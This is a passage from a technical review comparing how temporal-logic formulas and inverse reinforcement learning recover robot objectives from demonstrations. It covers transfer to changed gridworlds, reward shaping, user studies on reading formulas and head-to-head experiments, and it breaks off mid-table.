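The program spent about two-thirds of the shorter running time solving the initial problem, which used every history of up to six steps. It then queried at most 250 pairs for each step it added. In 29 of 30 trials with the larger sample of candidates, only the correct machine remained by step 13. When the program picked pairs at random, 378 candidates remained on average.

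A program can answer these queries with exact probabilities, but a person would have to repeat the same thirteen steps many times, for hundreds of histories, so the method is not yet a practical way to learn by watching people. Shehab and colleagues call it a foundation, not a complete practical solution. They tested it only on 4-by-4 grids, with two tasks and one variation in the shape of the rooms.

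The method recovers labels only up to renaming. The patrol task therefore has 36 solutions, because there are six ways to name the memory states and six ways to name the labels, and all 36 fit the behaviour equally well. This hardly matters on a map of 16 cells, where a person can see that one label covers exactly the cells of one room. On the recharge grid, the method could in principle discover that one group of tiles makes the robot take detours and another group stops the detours. A person who could see the colours would recognise water and drying tiles, and could supply the word "wet". If the states were camera images or joint angles, a person would have no map to check the labels against.

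## Whether the learned objective works in a new environment

An inferred objective should still apply after somebody moves the walls, the tiles or the robot. Researchers in both specification inference and inverse reinforcement learning claim this as an advantage of their approach, and each group has examples in which the other's approach fails.

### A path through lava

The best-known example of a learned reward failing in a changed environment comes from the 2017 paper by Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues. They removed the water and drying tiles from the recharge grid, leaving the task of reaching a yellow recharge tile while avoiding red lava tiles, and learned a reward with maximum-entropy IRL. With a discount factor of 0.69, a robot that maximises this reward avoids the lava and recharges. They then deleted only the yellow tile in the top left. A safe route to another yellow tile still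 existed, but the route with the highest discounted reward now went through lava.

For example, suppose the robot gets a reward of 10 for reaching yellow, which ends the episode, and −2 for each step on red. These numbers are illustrative, not from the paper.

| Grid | Route | Discounted sum | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | safe, yellow at step 3 | $10 \times 0.69^3$ | 3.29 |
| Original | lava at step 2, yellow at step 4 | $10 \times 0.69^4 - 2 \times 0.69^2$ | 1.31 |
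| One yellow tile fewer | safe, yellow at step 9 | $10 \times 0.69^9$ | 0.35 |
| One yellow tile fewer | lava at step 2, yellow at step 4 | $10 \times 0.69^4 - 2 \times 0.69^2$ | 1.31 |

The lava route has the same value on both grids. Deleting the tile only lengthens the best safe route, and each extra step reduces that route's value by 31%.

A penalty above about 4 would have kept the robot out of the lava here. In this simplified version, a penalty above 6.9 would do so on every grid, because the reward for yellow comes at least one step after the lava. A reward can therefore express the rule well enough, but the demonstrations don't show how large the penalty has to be. The safe route on the original grid was also the shortest, so a robot would take it whether the penalty was 0, 2 or 20.

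Maximum-entropy IRL doesn't determine the size of the red weight either. If no demonstration touches lava, the gradient for that weight stays negative however low the weight gets, so its final value depends on when the program stops or on a limit someone has set.

Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues note that a different discount factor would fix the behaviour, but that needing someone to find it defeats the purpose of learning the task automatically. With the illustrative numbers, a discount factor of 0.95 is slightly too low and 0.99 is high enough.

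The formula $H\,\neg\text{red} \wedge P\,\text{yellow}$ assigns 1 to the safe route and 0 to the lava route on both grids. The length of the detour makes no difference as long as the episode allows nine steps.

### Adding a rule to what the robot already knows

The robot that learned the drying rule in the 2017 experiment by Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues already had this formula. Joining the new rule to it takes one "and":

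$$\big(H\,\neg\text{red} \wedge P\,\text{yellow}\big) \wedge H\big((\text{yellow} \wedge P\,\text{blue}) \Rightarrow (\neg\text{blue}\ S\ \text{brown})\big).$$

A trace has the value 1 only if it satisfies both parts, so success on one cannot make up for failure on the other.

Adding two rewards, by contrast, lets the robot trade one task off against the other. Suppose recharging earns a reward of 10, recharging while wet carries a penalty of 3, and a wet robot is one step from yellow but needs three steps if it dries off on the way. At a discount factor of 0.69, going straight there is worth $7 \times 0.69 = 4.83$ and drying off first is worth $10 \times 0.69^3 = 3.29$, so the robot recharges wet. Some newer methods combine rewards more carefully, but Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues point out that these only limit how far the robot falls short of doing well on both tasks. The robot could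 therefore still step into lava.

This evidence comes from a single gridworld example, and the setup favoured the method because the robot already knew half the task and the grammar contained the other half. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues checked that some trace satisfies the joint formula. They argued that the formula still applies after changes like the deleted tile, but they did not test this in a second experiment. They also did not try to teach the drying rule to a reward learner.

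### Why one environment leaves the reward open

More demonstrations might have settled the lava penalty. IRL has another problem that remains even with unlimited demonstrations, as Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain. It comes from reward shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell analysed in 1999. Take any function $\Phi$ of the state and change the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ to

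$$\hat r(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

The added terms cancel over a whole trace because the $\gamma\,\Phi(s')$ from each step offsets the discounted $-\Phi$ from the next. Only $-\Phi(s_0)$ is left, and it is the same for every plan, so the best behaviour does not change. An observer therefore cannot tell which $\Phi$, if any, is part of the reward.

The cancellation can fail if the learner attaches the reward to actions and those actions later lead to different states. Suppose tiles A and B and a yellow tile lie in a row from west to east, reaching yellow gives a reward of 1, and $\gamma = 0.9$. Let $\Phi$ be 5 at B and 0 everywhere else. Going east from A then gives a reward of $0.9 \times 5 = 4.5$, and going east from B gives $1 - 5 = -4$. The discounted total from A is $4.5 - 0.9 \times 4 = 0.9$, the same as under the true reward.

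Now suppose there is a wall between A and B. Going east from A leaves the robot at A, but the learned reward for that move is still 4.5. The robot gets the most reward by pushing against the wall forever, for a total of 45, even though it could walk around the wall to the yellow tile.

The added terms also stop cancelling when the discount factor changes, because the learner built them with the old one. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that a reward learned from behaviour in one environment is not, in general, guaranteed to transfer to different dynamics or a different discount factor. Retuning the discount factor may therefore keep a particular robot out of the lava, but it is not guaranteed to work in general.

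### Rewards that depend only on the state

Fu and colleagues remove the shaping by making the reward depend only on the current state. The learned reward can then assign value to being at A or B, but not to moving east from A. They prove that if the true reward also depends only on the state, a state-only reward that fully explains the demonstrator's policy in one environment equals the true reward up to a constant. It therefore transfers to any dynamics.

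The proof requires that chains of links connect all the states in the first environment, where two states are linked if the robot can reach both in one step from the same state. A chessboard on which the robot must move one square at every step does not meet this condition, because each move takes it to a square of the other colour. A bonus for standing on black would therefore not affect its behaviour there. On a board where it may stand still, it would stop on a black square and collect the bonus. If the demonstrator had also been free to stand still, its behaviour would have shown whether the bonus existed.

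Their algorithm, adversarial IRL, trains a classifier to distinguish the demonstrator's steps from those of a policy, while the policy learns to fool the classifier. The classifier's score contains the term

$$f(s,s') = g(s) + \gamma\,h(s') - h(s),$$

where $g$ and $h$ are neural networks. During training $h$ absorbs the shaping, so $g$ is the reward to take to the next environment.

In one test, a simulated point had to go round the left side of a wall during training and round the right side afterwards. Only adversarial IRL with a state-only reward reached the goal consistently. Agents trained on rewards for both states and actions took the old path, which was now blocked. In another test, Fu and colleagues shrank and disabled the two front legs of a simulated four-legged robot that had to move forward. With the transferred reward, the robot learned to turn and crawl on its hind legs. It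 scored 130 on average, compared with −59 for a policy imitated from the intact robot and 316 for an agent trained on the true reward.

State-only rewards would not have prevented the lava failure, since that reward was already state-only ("red" and "yellow" describe the current tile). The theorem assumes that the learner knows the demonstrator's policy exactly, including how often the demonstrator would enter lava by mistake, which a handful of traces can't show. The theorem also covers changes to how the robot moves, whereas deleting a yellow tile changes only the features of a state.

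### Demonstrations from several environments

Another remedy is to watch the demonstrator in more than one environment. A single demonstration on the altered lava grid would have narrowed the range of possible penalties. If the demonstrator deliberately took the nine-step route, the penalty in the illustrative numbers would have to be above 4.

Earlier proofs showed that demonstrations in two environments can determine the reward up to a constant, provided the transition probabilities meet a rank condition and the learner knows the demonstrator's policies exactly. In *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) show that if the learner knows the policies only approximately, it can recover a badly wrong reward even when the rank condition holds. Their example has one good state and one bad state, and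 actions have no effect in the first environment and almost none in the second. The rank condition holds however small that effect is, but a reward with the good and bad states swapped explains the behaviour nearly as well as the true one. A robot that learns the swapped reward will try to leave the good state in a new environment where its actions matter.

They therefore measure how different the environments are by an angle $\theta$ between the sets of shaping terms that each one leaves undetected. If the demonstrators are optimal for the learned reward to within $\hat\varepsilon$, the loss in any new environment is at most a constant times

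$$\frac{\hat\varepsilon}{\sin^2(\theta/2)}.$$

Halving a small angle roughly quadruples this bound. The constant can also be very large. With four actions and a discount factor of 0.9, one of its factors is $4^{12}$, or about 17 million. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour stress that the bound describes a worst case. On a windy gridworld, rewards learned under two wind directions transferred better to a third when the training winds were stronger, as the theory predicts. But the learner had between 1,000 and 1,000,000 demonstrations from each environment, not five. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also prove that a reward from one environment transfers approximately to others with sufficiently similar dynamics.

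Choosing the environments well reduces the number of demonstrations needed. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) let the learner choose the demonstrator's next environment. It picks the one that would reveal most about the parts of the reward it is still unsure of. Their bound on the loss in a new environment has two parts. The first shrinks as demonstrations accumulate. The second comes from aspects of the reward that none of the available environments reveals, so more demonstrations in those environments don't reduce it.

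The test used randomly generated environments with 20 states and five actions. Each learner got 100 demonstrations, either from a set of ten environments or from a single one of them. The table gives the worst loss over 1,000 unseen environments, multiplied by 100.

| Method | Training environments all about equally different | Some similar, some very different |
|---|---|---|
| IRL, learner chooses the environment | 2.9 | 12.6 |
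| IRL, each environment in turn | 3.2 | 19.6 |
| Copying actions from one environment | 15.1 | 20.0 |
| IRL in one environment | 18.2 | 24.4 |

A reward learned in one environment did worse than copying the demonstrator's actions there. This counts against the usual argument that a reward transfers to new environments better than a policy does, at least when the learner has seen only one environment.

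In a maze task, the learner surprisingly often picked mazes in which walls blocked every goal. The demonstrator then wandered at random, which showed that no ordinary square was worth more than another. However, all these environments were small, and the approach requires someone who can rebuild the environment on request.

Demonstrations from only one source environment do not fully determine the reward, so a further assumption is needed. In *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026) have the designer fix a normalisation, for example by setting the reward of one action in every state. The demonstrations then determine the rest. They prove that solving for the source reward and the new policy together removes the first-order effect of certain errors in the source estimate, whereas learning the reward first and then planning with it does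 not. Results in a simulator of sepsis treatment agreed with the theory. However, the demonstrations cannot confirm that the normalisation is right, and more data will not correct it if it is wrong.

### How a formula fails to transfer

To reuse a formula, software needs a model of the new environment and a labelling function, and then rebuilds the product. Watanabe and colleagues tried this in work published in January 2026. Their learner receives only sequences of labels, which it arranges in a tree. It merges branches that continue in similar ways and returns an automaton whose transition probabilities record what the demonstrators did most often.

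Watanabe and colleagues used a learned automaton for the recharge task on new grids, including one where lava left only the bottom-right charger within reach, and with a robot that could move only diagonally. The plans were correct each time. In the underwater task, they moved the fish into the vehicle's path to the shipwreck. The vehicle then visited the fish first, which the task allows, although the demonstrators had usually gone to the wreck first. These are good results for formulas and automata, but they did not run IRL on the same grids.

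A formula can still fail in a new environment, and one reason is that its labels may be wrong there. Suppose the drying mats in another building are grey. The labelling function returns the empty set on them, so a wet robot standing on a mat still counts as wet. If the building has a brown rug that dries nothing, the robot can cross it, recharge while wet and still satisfy the formula. The planner receives only the labels, so it cannot detect either mistake. A reward with "on brown" as a feature would fail in the same way.

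The new environment may also make the task impossible. If lava surrounds every charger, all plans violate the formula and count as equally bad, as they did for the robot blown into water that it had learned never to touch. Software can detect an impossible task before the robot moves if the map and labels are right. Somebody then has to decide which failure is least bad, perhaps using Kasenberg and Scheutz's violation cost, which distinguishes one step in lava from ten.

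An accidental detail in the demonstrations can make a feasible task look impossible. Watanabe and colleagues gave their learner the five demonstrations from the 2017 recharge experiment. In every one that used a drying tile, the robot reached the charger one step later, so the learned automaton requires the robot to reach the charger exactly one step after the drying tile. This is harmless on the original grid, but on a grid where the nearest charger is two steps from any drying tile, a robot that gets wet cannot complete the learned task. More varied demonstrations would correct this. The 2017 method avoided the problem because its grammar has no "next" operator, but it could not have learned a rule that needs one.

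A perfect record in the new environment can be very weak evidence that the robot has learned the drying rule. On a grid without water, every trace satisfies the rule, even if the robot would recharge while wet given the chance. A tester therefore has to count how often the robot got wet and then recharged, as well as how often it satisfied the rule. A robot can also satisfy the rule by never recharging, and only the separate requirement to reach yellow prevents this.

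Some mistakes come from situations that the first grid left out. If brown tiles surrounded all the water there, the robot could not leave the water without drying off. Specifications with and without the drying rule would then accept exactly the same walks. They would have the same $p$ and $q$ in the 2017 score, and no number of demonstrations on that grid could separate them. Shaping creates the same difficulty for rewards, because two objectives can agree on everything that can happen in one environment and disagree in the next.

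Now put a river between the charger and a robot that has learned "never touch blue" from dry demonstrations. The robot can no longer complete its task, although it could cross, dry off and recharge. A finite penalty works better here. With the earlier illustrative numbers and a penalty of 0.5 for water, crossing at step 2 and recharging at step 5 is worth

$$10 \times 0.69^5 - 0.5 \times 0.69^2 \approx 1.33,$$

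while staying put is worth nothing. The same willingness to trade that sent the robot through lava gets it across the river, though it may still recharge wet.

### When the environment can act against the robot

A new environment may also contain people or vehicles that get in the way. Watanabe and colleagues model this as a game in which the robot and the environment take turns. The robot needs a strategy that completes the learned task whatever the environment does. This is stricter than planning for random wind, because the robot has to allow for the environment's worst possible move on every turn.

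The algorithm combines the game with the learned automaton and works backwards from the completed task. On the robot's turns it keeps the best options, and on the environment's turns it assumes the move that is worst for the robot. It tracks the robot's energy use and a preference cost, which is lower for plans that resemble the demonstrations. If the environment can block the task forever from some state, that state's cost stays infinite, which shows that no strategy can guarantee success from there.

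In one test, an underwater vehicle had to find a shipwreck and catch fish that could swim anywhere, while avoiding another vehicle. One strategy guaranteed an energy cost of at most 40 and a preference cost of at most 40.7. Another raised the energy limit to 59 but lowered the preference limit to 20.0. Watanabe and colleagues simulated 1,000 plays against randomly chosen environment strategies, and the robot completed the task within the guaranteed limits every time. Random opponents are much easier than the worst case, so the support for the guarantee comes from the proof rather than these simulations. The combined game had 15,626 states, and computing the possible trade-offs between the two costs took about 18 minutes.

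They also had a robot arm make cocktails next to a person who could borrow the bottles. In one run, the arm moved a bottle it did not need yet, to avoid a longer trip if the person took the next one. In the model, the person can borrow each bottle only once, cannot borrow while the arm is holding something, and must return the bottle within two robot actions. The guarantee would no longer apply if a real person kept a bottle past that limit.

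The guarantee also covers only the task that the automaton describes. When Watanabe and colleagues allowed more aggressive merging, the automaton from the five recharge demonstrations lost both the lava rule and the drying rule and required only that the robot reach a charger. A strategy that is certain to complete that task may take the robot through lava. They prevented this by writing a safety formula by hand and allowing only merges that respected it, so the lava rule came from the designers rather than the demonstrations.

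## Who can read and check the result

People have to notice that a lava rule is missing before they can restore it. Researchers who learn formulas often say that logic makes this easier because formulas are interpretable, but "interpretable" can mean at least three things: a person can restate the objective in ordinary language, a person can predict what behaviour it leads to, or a program can answer exact questions about it. An objective can meet one of these criteria without meeting the others, even on the recharge grid.

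### One rule in two forms

The drying rule is $H\big((\text{yellow} \wedge P\,\text{blue}) \Rightarrow (\neg\text{blue}\ S\ \text{brown})\big)$. A reward can express something similar if the state includes the bit that records wetness. Suppose each episode ends at the first recharge and a learner returned the following illustrative rewards.

| Tile | Reward if dry | Reward if wet |
|---|---|---|
| yellow | 10 | 7 |
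| red | −2 | −2 |
| any other | 0 | 0 |

A learner that fits every state separately would return 128 numbers, and a reader would first have to spot this pattern in them.

Both the formula and the table are easy to restate in words, as long as the symbols have names. Under the formula, a robot that gets wet must dry off before it recharges. The table means that recharging is good, recharging dry is better, and lava is bad.

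The behavior of a robot with these rewards is harder to predict. A wet robot gets 7 if it goes straight to yellow and 10 if it dries off first, but a detour of $k$ extra steps reduces the 10 to $10\gamma^k$. The robot therefore dries off only if $\gamma^k$ is above 0.7.

| Discount factor | Longest detour the robot will make to dry off |
|---|---|
| 0.69 | none |
| 0.9 | 3 steps |
| 0.99 | 35 steps |

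The rewards are the same in all three rows. A reader needs the discount factor and a map, as well as the rewards, to know whether the robot will obey the drying rule.

A reader can check a single walk against the formula by following the walk and checking each visit to yellow. But the formula also allows the robot to swim for no reason, stay in the water forever, or never recharge, and someone who can restate the rule correctly may not think of these cases. Judging whether a learned formula is safe is much harder than judging one walk, because safety depends on all the walks the formula allows.

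A program can compute exactly what a robot with these rewards will do on a given map, including how likely it is to recharge while wet. A program can also use the formula to check every possible walk at once, for example to find out whether any walk satisfies one rule but breaks another.

### How well people read formulas

Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) began the research in *Little Tricky Logic* after a talk on robot planning in which the speaker and most of the audience missed a mistake in the speaker's introduction to LTL. They then tested students and researchers on translating between formulas and English, in both directions. In *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, Greenman, Prasad and colleagues later gave similar tasks to beginners and to experts at a symposium. The table shows how often each group was wrong.

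| Group | Formula into English | English into formula |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students on a logic course | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers with some experience of LTL | 15% | 28% |
| 24 symposium attendees and colleagues | 20% | 34% |
| 31 students new to temporal logic | 48% | 66% |

The groups answered different sets of questions, so small differences between the rows mean little. Still, every group found writing formulas harder than reading them.

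A person can translate a formula correctly and still misunderstand it. A student can turn "red until green" into "red is on until green is on" without knowing that the green light must eventually come on. Greenman and colleagues therefore also showed people specific traces and asked whether each one satisfied a formula. About half of the 57 students believed that "until" could hold even if the second condition never came true, as did 9 of 11 students who later explained their reasoning aloud. Many of these students would have missed the difference between the two versions of the drying rule, only one of which requires a wet robot to reach a brown tile eventually.

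The difficulty of writing formulas matters because anyone who corrects a learned formula has to write one. Liu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, learn an STL formula together with a policy, so that a person can add rules to the formula and retrain the policy. They argue that a learned reward is too hard to interpret for this, and they show such edits working in two simulations. But even researchers were wrong more than a quarter of the time on the kind of editing that Arnold and colleagues wanted instructors to do. A reward is easier to edit, since anyone can change −2 to −5, but working out what the change does requires a planner.

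Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, asked people to consider everything a formula allows, which none of these tasks requires. They recruited 62 people, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods, and gave each participant 30 problems about a game of capture the flag on a grid. Each problem showed a map and an STL specification for one team. Participants had to decide whether every plan that satisfied the specification would win, whether some such plan could lose, or whether no plan could satisfy it.

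Participants in the study by Siu and colleagues judged whether specifications guaranteed a win. They were right 45% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from guessing evenly among the three possible answers. They tended to approve specifications, so they were usually right about those that guaranteed a win and usually wrong about those that allowed a loss. Siu and colleagues suggest that people stopped checking once they found one winning plan, and someone who checks a robot this way can miss dangerous cases.

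Each problem showed the specification as a raw formula, an English version or a decision tree. The format made no significant difference to accuracy, so unfamiliar symbols cannot fully explain the mistakes. People familiar with formal methods were slightly more accurate, but they were about equally confident whether they were right or wrong.

Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, tried to help people check specifications by having them construct examples. The 55 participants answered either "valid" or "invalid". Some had to support "valid" with three winning walks that satisfied the specification, or "invalid" with one losing walk that satisfied it.

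| Condition | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| No examples required | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Examples, without feedback | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Examples, with software checking each one | 67% | 40 minutes |

The differences in accuracy were not significant, although the examples nearly doubled the time taken. In the group without feedback, 34% of the walks broke the specification they were supposed to satisfy. When a specification was invalid, people who answered wrongly were more likely to have drawn walks that satisfied it. They understood the formula well enough to find good behaviour but did not find the bad behaviour it also allowed. One participant had a better approach to finding it: "I imagined my robot was 'suicidal' and was trying to get tagged."

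People would probably do better on the drying rule than these results suggest. The rule has ten symbols, not counting brackets, while the specifications had 17 to 49 in the first study and 43 to 97 in the second, and most participants were new to the task. However, Siu told MIT News that the rule sets were much shorter than those of any real system.

Claims that formulas are readable have mostly gone untested. Siu and colleagues found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that made such a claim, and none had tested it on people other than the authors. Hurley and colleagues make the same criticism of six papers, including the one by Liu and colleagues and one by Chou, Ozay and Berenson on learning formulas from suboptimal demonstrations.

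### Questions a program can settle

A program can check whether any trace satisfies a formula, a search that people do badly, by translating the formula into an automaton and looking for a path from the start to an accepting state. The formula is trivial, meaning that every trace satisfies it, if the program finds no trace that satisfies its negation. Kasenberg and Scheutz give the example $G\,\top$, "always true", which fits any behaviour. Formula $A$ implies formula $B$ if no trace satisfies $A \wedge \neg B$.

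The answers are exact, but they can take a long time to compute. Deciding whether an LTL formula can be satisfied is PSPACE-complete, so in practice the time can grow exponentially with the length of the formula. *LTL Goal Specifications Revisited*, by Bauer and Haslum, shows that the problem is still PSPACE-complete for finite traces if one treats the last state as repeating forever.

When two formulas differ, the same kind of search finds a trace that separates them. Take the robot that stayed dry in every demonstration, so that its learner cannot decide between "never touch blue" and the drying rule. Add to each the requirements to reach yellow and avoid red, and let the episode end at the first recharge. The program runs both automata side by side and tries every label from every pair of states, shortest traces first. It soon gets to this sequence:

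| Trace so far | Automaton with the drying rule | Automaton with "never touch blue" |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | dry | in progress |
| blue | wet | failed |
| blue, brown | dry | failed |
| blue, brown, yellow | done | failed |

The formulas differ on whether a robot may get wet, dry off and recharge. Someone who knows the task can immediately confirm that it may, which eliminates the false rule.

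The whole search reaches only six pairs of states. The "never touch blue" automaton does not accept in any pair where the other rejects, which proves that the stricter task implies the looser one. If the program had found no disagreement in either direction, the two formulas would be equivalent, and a person would not need to choose between them.

*Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (Roy and Huang, 2026) builds a complete learner from such questions. The learner starts with a sample of labelled traces and lists every formula up to a given size that fits them. It takes the smallest as its hypothesis, picks another formula from the list, and searches for a trace that one accepts and the other rejects. The teacher says only whether that trace is acceptable. Either answer eliminates one of the two, along with every other formula that misclassifies the trace.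 If no such trace exists, the learner discards the second formula without asking.

The tests covered 36 target formulas, some over arbitrary traces and some in small simulated environments such as a taxi grid. In all 180 runs, the learner found a formula equivalent to the target, searching lists of up to 5.1 million candidates. Including the initial sample, it needed an average of 16.2 labelled traces for arbitrary traces and 12.5 in the environments.

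Two formulas are "equivalent" in an environment if they agree on every trace that can occur there, even if they differ on other traces. On the taxi grid, "eventually deliver" and "eventually pick up, and after that deliver" counted as the same task, because the taxi cannot deliver a passenger it has not picked up.

The teacher was a program that knew the target formula and made no errors, and the learner's limit on formula size was only one above the target's size. A single wrong label from a person would permanently eliminate the true formula. The learner can also request hints in plain language, such as whether a required event is missing. Correct hints that narrowed the search reduced the number of labels by up to 16%. Incorrect hints could exclude the target, and the number of successful runs in the environments then fell from 80 out of 80 to 43.

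*Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages* (Prasad, Austen and colleagues, 2026) reports evidence from human users. Its tool, PICK, also shows users examples on which candidate expressions disagree, two at a time where possible. To allow for mistakes, PICK eliminates a candidate only after two votes against it. In early trials with a threshold of one vote, many people eliminated every candidate.

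Fifty crowdworkers, who were not assumed to know LTL, did three tasks about coloured lights. Their candidate formulas had been written by LTL-trained people in earlier studies and included those people's mistakes. The crowdworkers ended up with the right formula 56% of the time, compared with 43% and 44% for the trained people. The comparison favours the crowdworkers, because they had the right formula among their candidates, while the trained people had to write one from scratch. Most of the advantage also came from a single task, "red is on in exactly one state".

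PICK's trials on other formal languages provide better evidence. In these trials, a control group read the candidates and chose one directly. On one set of access-control rules, 40% chose correctly by reading, compared with 66% to 70% by judging examples. On a pattern-matching problem, 22% chose correctly by reading and 60% to 72% by judging examples. Not every problem showed a significant gain, but people seem to judge concrete cases better than abstract expressions.

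### Questions one can ask of a reward

A reward with few features can be easier to check than a formula in one respect, because it shows how much each feature matters. In the table above, the penalty is 3 for recharging while wet and 2 for a step in lava. A reader who thinks stepping in lava is worse can object immediately. A formula that forbids both treats them as equally bad, so it can't contain a wrong ranking, but it also doesn't tell the reader which is worse.

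The weights are easiest to interpret when most of them are zero, and a learner can encourage this by penalising nonzero weights. Even then, they are hard to interpret if features occur together. If every wet tile on the grid were also shaded, a learner could attribute the avoidance of those tiles to "wet", "shaded" or both, and each would explain the demonstrations equally well.

A reward can also be written as a decision tree. For example, the questions "Is the robot on yellow? If so, is it wet?" lead to a reward of 7 or 10, and a reader has to follow only one branch to find the reward for any state. This makes the reward easier to restate, but planning is still necessary. Siu and colleagues found that presenting formulas as decision trees did not improve accuracy, but they did not test decision trees for rewards.

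Comparing two rewards number by number can mislead, because shaping changes the numbers without changing the best behaviour, as in the earlier row of tiles. Adam Gleave and colleagues proposed a distance in 2020, called EPIC, that removes shaping before it compares anything. It first replaces each reward $r(s,a,s')$ with

$$r(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma\, r(s',A,S') - r(s,A,S') - \gamma\, r(S,A,S')\big],$$

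where $A$ is a random action and $S$ and $S'$ are independent random states from the same distribution. If one adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward, the extra terms in this expression cancel exactly. EPIC then computes the correlation $\rho$ between the two adjusted rewards and returns $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$. Rewards that differ only by shaping, a constant or a positive scale are at distance 0, and exactly opposed ones are at distance 1.

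EPIC measures the distance between two rewards, but the demonstrator's true reward is unknown. It can show that two training runs found much the same reward, but both could be wrong. A small distance also does not guarantee the same behaviour. On the lava grid with one yellow tile missing, the robot crosses lava if the penalty is 4.0 and takes the safe route if it is 4.1. The choice of route matters to the robot's owner, but these two rewards are almost identical, and each gives both routes nearly the same score.

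Looking at what the robot would do is usually more informative. On a known map, a program can find the best policy for a reward and calculate the exact probability that the robot touches lava. Sometimes a short argument covers every map, as with the lava penalty of 6.9. A program can also look for a map on which two candidate rewards lead to different routes. Penalties of 2 and 5 give the same route on the original lava grid but different routes once the yellow tile is gone, so a person could look at the two routes and pick one. Such a map is the counterpart of a separating trace, but the program has to solve a planning problem for every map it tries, and if it finds no difference, there could still be one on a map it did not try.

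Watching a few random runs is a poor substitute for either search. Roy and Huang tested this for formulas, using a version of their learner that compared the hypothesis with only three rivals at a time. It returned 135 wrong formulas in the simulated environments. Sixty random runs exposed 3 of them, and 300 runs exposed 21. The undetected errors affected at most about 0.2% of random runs. There is no reason to expect random runs to work better on rewards, and a planner does not act at random, so it will steer toward a rare situation if that situation offers more reward.

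No study appears to have asked people to find errors in both temporal formulas and rewards. The experiments on reading formulas had no group that read rewards, so 45% accuracy on formulas could be better or worse than the same people would achieve with a table of rewards. A fair test would put the same mistake in both, such as leaving out the drying rule, and ask each group what a wet robot will do on the same map.

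## Experiments that set the two approaches against each other

A fair test would give a formula learner and a reward learner the same demonstrations, labels and memory, and then count how often each robot does what the demonstrator wanted. Most published comparisons fall short because the method that uses logic also starts with more information. A better score may therefore come from either the logic or the extra information.

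### Formulas that people supply

Some of the widest margins over IRL come from experiments in which people write the formulas. In *Learning from Demonstrations using Signal Temporal Logic*, Puranic, Deshmukh and Nikolaidis (2021) use such formulas to grade demonstrations and turn the grades into a reward, but they do not infer any formula from behaviour.

For a grid with obstacles, the user writes three formulas: never stand on an obstacle, eventually reach the goal, and reach it within a time limit. The program then does the following:

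1. It gives more weight to formulas that depend on fewer others. Avoiding obstacles comes first, then reaching the goal, then speed, and the weights work out at about 67%, 24% and 9%.
2. It measures how strongly a demonstration satisfies each formula. The weighted sum is the demonstration's grade.
3. If a demonstration satisfies the formulas, the states along it earn a positive reward, with more for later states. If it hits an obstacle, only the states where it did so earn a negative reward.
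4. It ranks the demonstrations by grade and adds up their rewards, counting the higher-ranked ones more heavily.

The robot learns a policy from this reward by Q-learning, a standard trial-and-error method. During learning, the program also uses the formulas to adjust the reward according to how well the path so far satisfies the obstacle rule, and to end an attempt as soon as the robot breaks that rule.

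The baseline was maximum causal entropy IRL, which received optimal demonstrations and no formulas. The table shows how many demonstrations each method used. In FrozenLake, an agent has to cross ice with holes in it, and in Mountain Car, an underpowered car has to get up a hill.

| Task | Demonstrations for IRL | Demonstrations with formulas |
|---|---|---|
| 5-by-5 grid | 70 | 3 |
| 7-by-7 grid | 150 | 5 |
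| FrozenLake, 4 by 4 | 150 | 4 |
| FrozenLake, 8 by 8 | 800 | 5 |
| Mountain Car | 10–20 | 2–3 |

On the 5-by-5 grid, two of the three demonstrations were good and one was bad. Puranic and colleagues report that their reward was also closer to the true one, which was 2 at the goal, 0 on two cells to avoid and 1 everywhere else. They show pictures of the rewards side by side but don't report a numerical error. This is weak evidence, because shaping can make two rewards look different and still lead to the same behaviour. On Mountain Car, where the only formula was "reach the flag", both methods recovered very similar rewards.

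The large difference in the number of demonstrations doesn't show that the logic-based learner extracts more from each one. Optimal demonstrations never touch an obstacle, so the IRL learner had to work out from many detours which cells the demonstrator was avoiding. The logic-based learner started with a rule about obstacles, a rule about the goal and an example of a failure, so it hardly needed demonstrations. Puranic and colleagues set the time limit by running a breadth-first search from the start to the goal, and the same search would solve the task by itself if it were kept off the obstacles.

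They also report that IRL could not recover a reward for visiting two goals, whereas their method visited both safely and in the shortest time. Their program learns how to reach each goal separately and then joins the routes. A reward over grid positions does not track which goals the robot has already visited, so the failure may come from that missing memory rather than from IRL itself.

Two years later, the same researchers moved on to simulated robot arms. Puranic, Deshmukh and Nikolaidis (2023), in *Signal Temporal Logic-Guided Apprenticeship Learning*, let the robot improve on its demonstrations by practising. They score a trace by

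$$\sum_i \rho_i - \lambda \sum_{i<j} |\rho_i - \rho_j|,$$

where $\rho_i$ is how strongly the trace satisfies formula $i$ and $\lambda$ is at least 0 and below 1. The second term penalises a robot that does very well on one formula and badly on another. Traces with strengths $(3, 0, 1)$ and $(2, 1, 1)$ both add up to 4, but with $\lambda = 0.5$ the first scores 1 and the second scores 3. The program keeps the best traces so far, fits a new reward to them, trains the robot on it and repeats.

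Each task had five demonstrations from an agent trained on an expert's hand-written reward. One demonstration failed for the cube task and two failed for the door task. People again supplied the formulas. The door formulas required the robot to reach the handle and turn the hinge by more than 0.3 radians (about 17 degrees).

| Task | Success rate with formulas | Demonstrations with formulas | Demonstrations for IRL |
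|---|---|---|---|
| Move the arm to a pose | over 99% | 5 | 50 |
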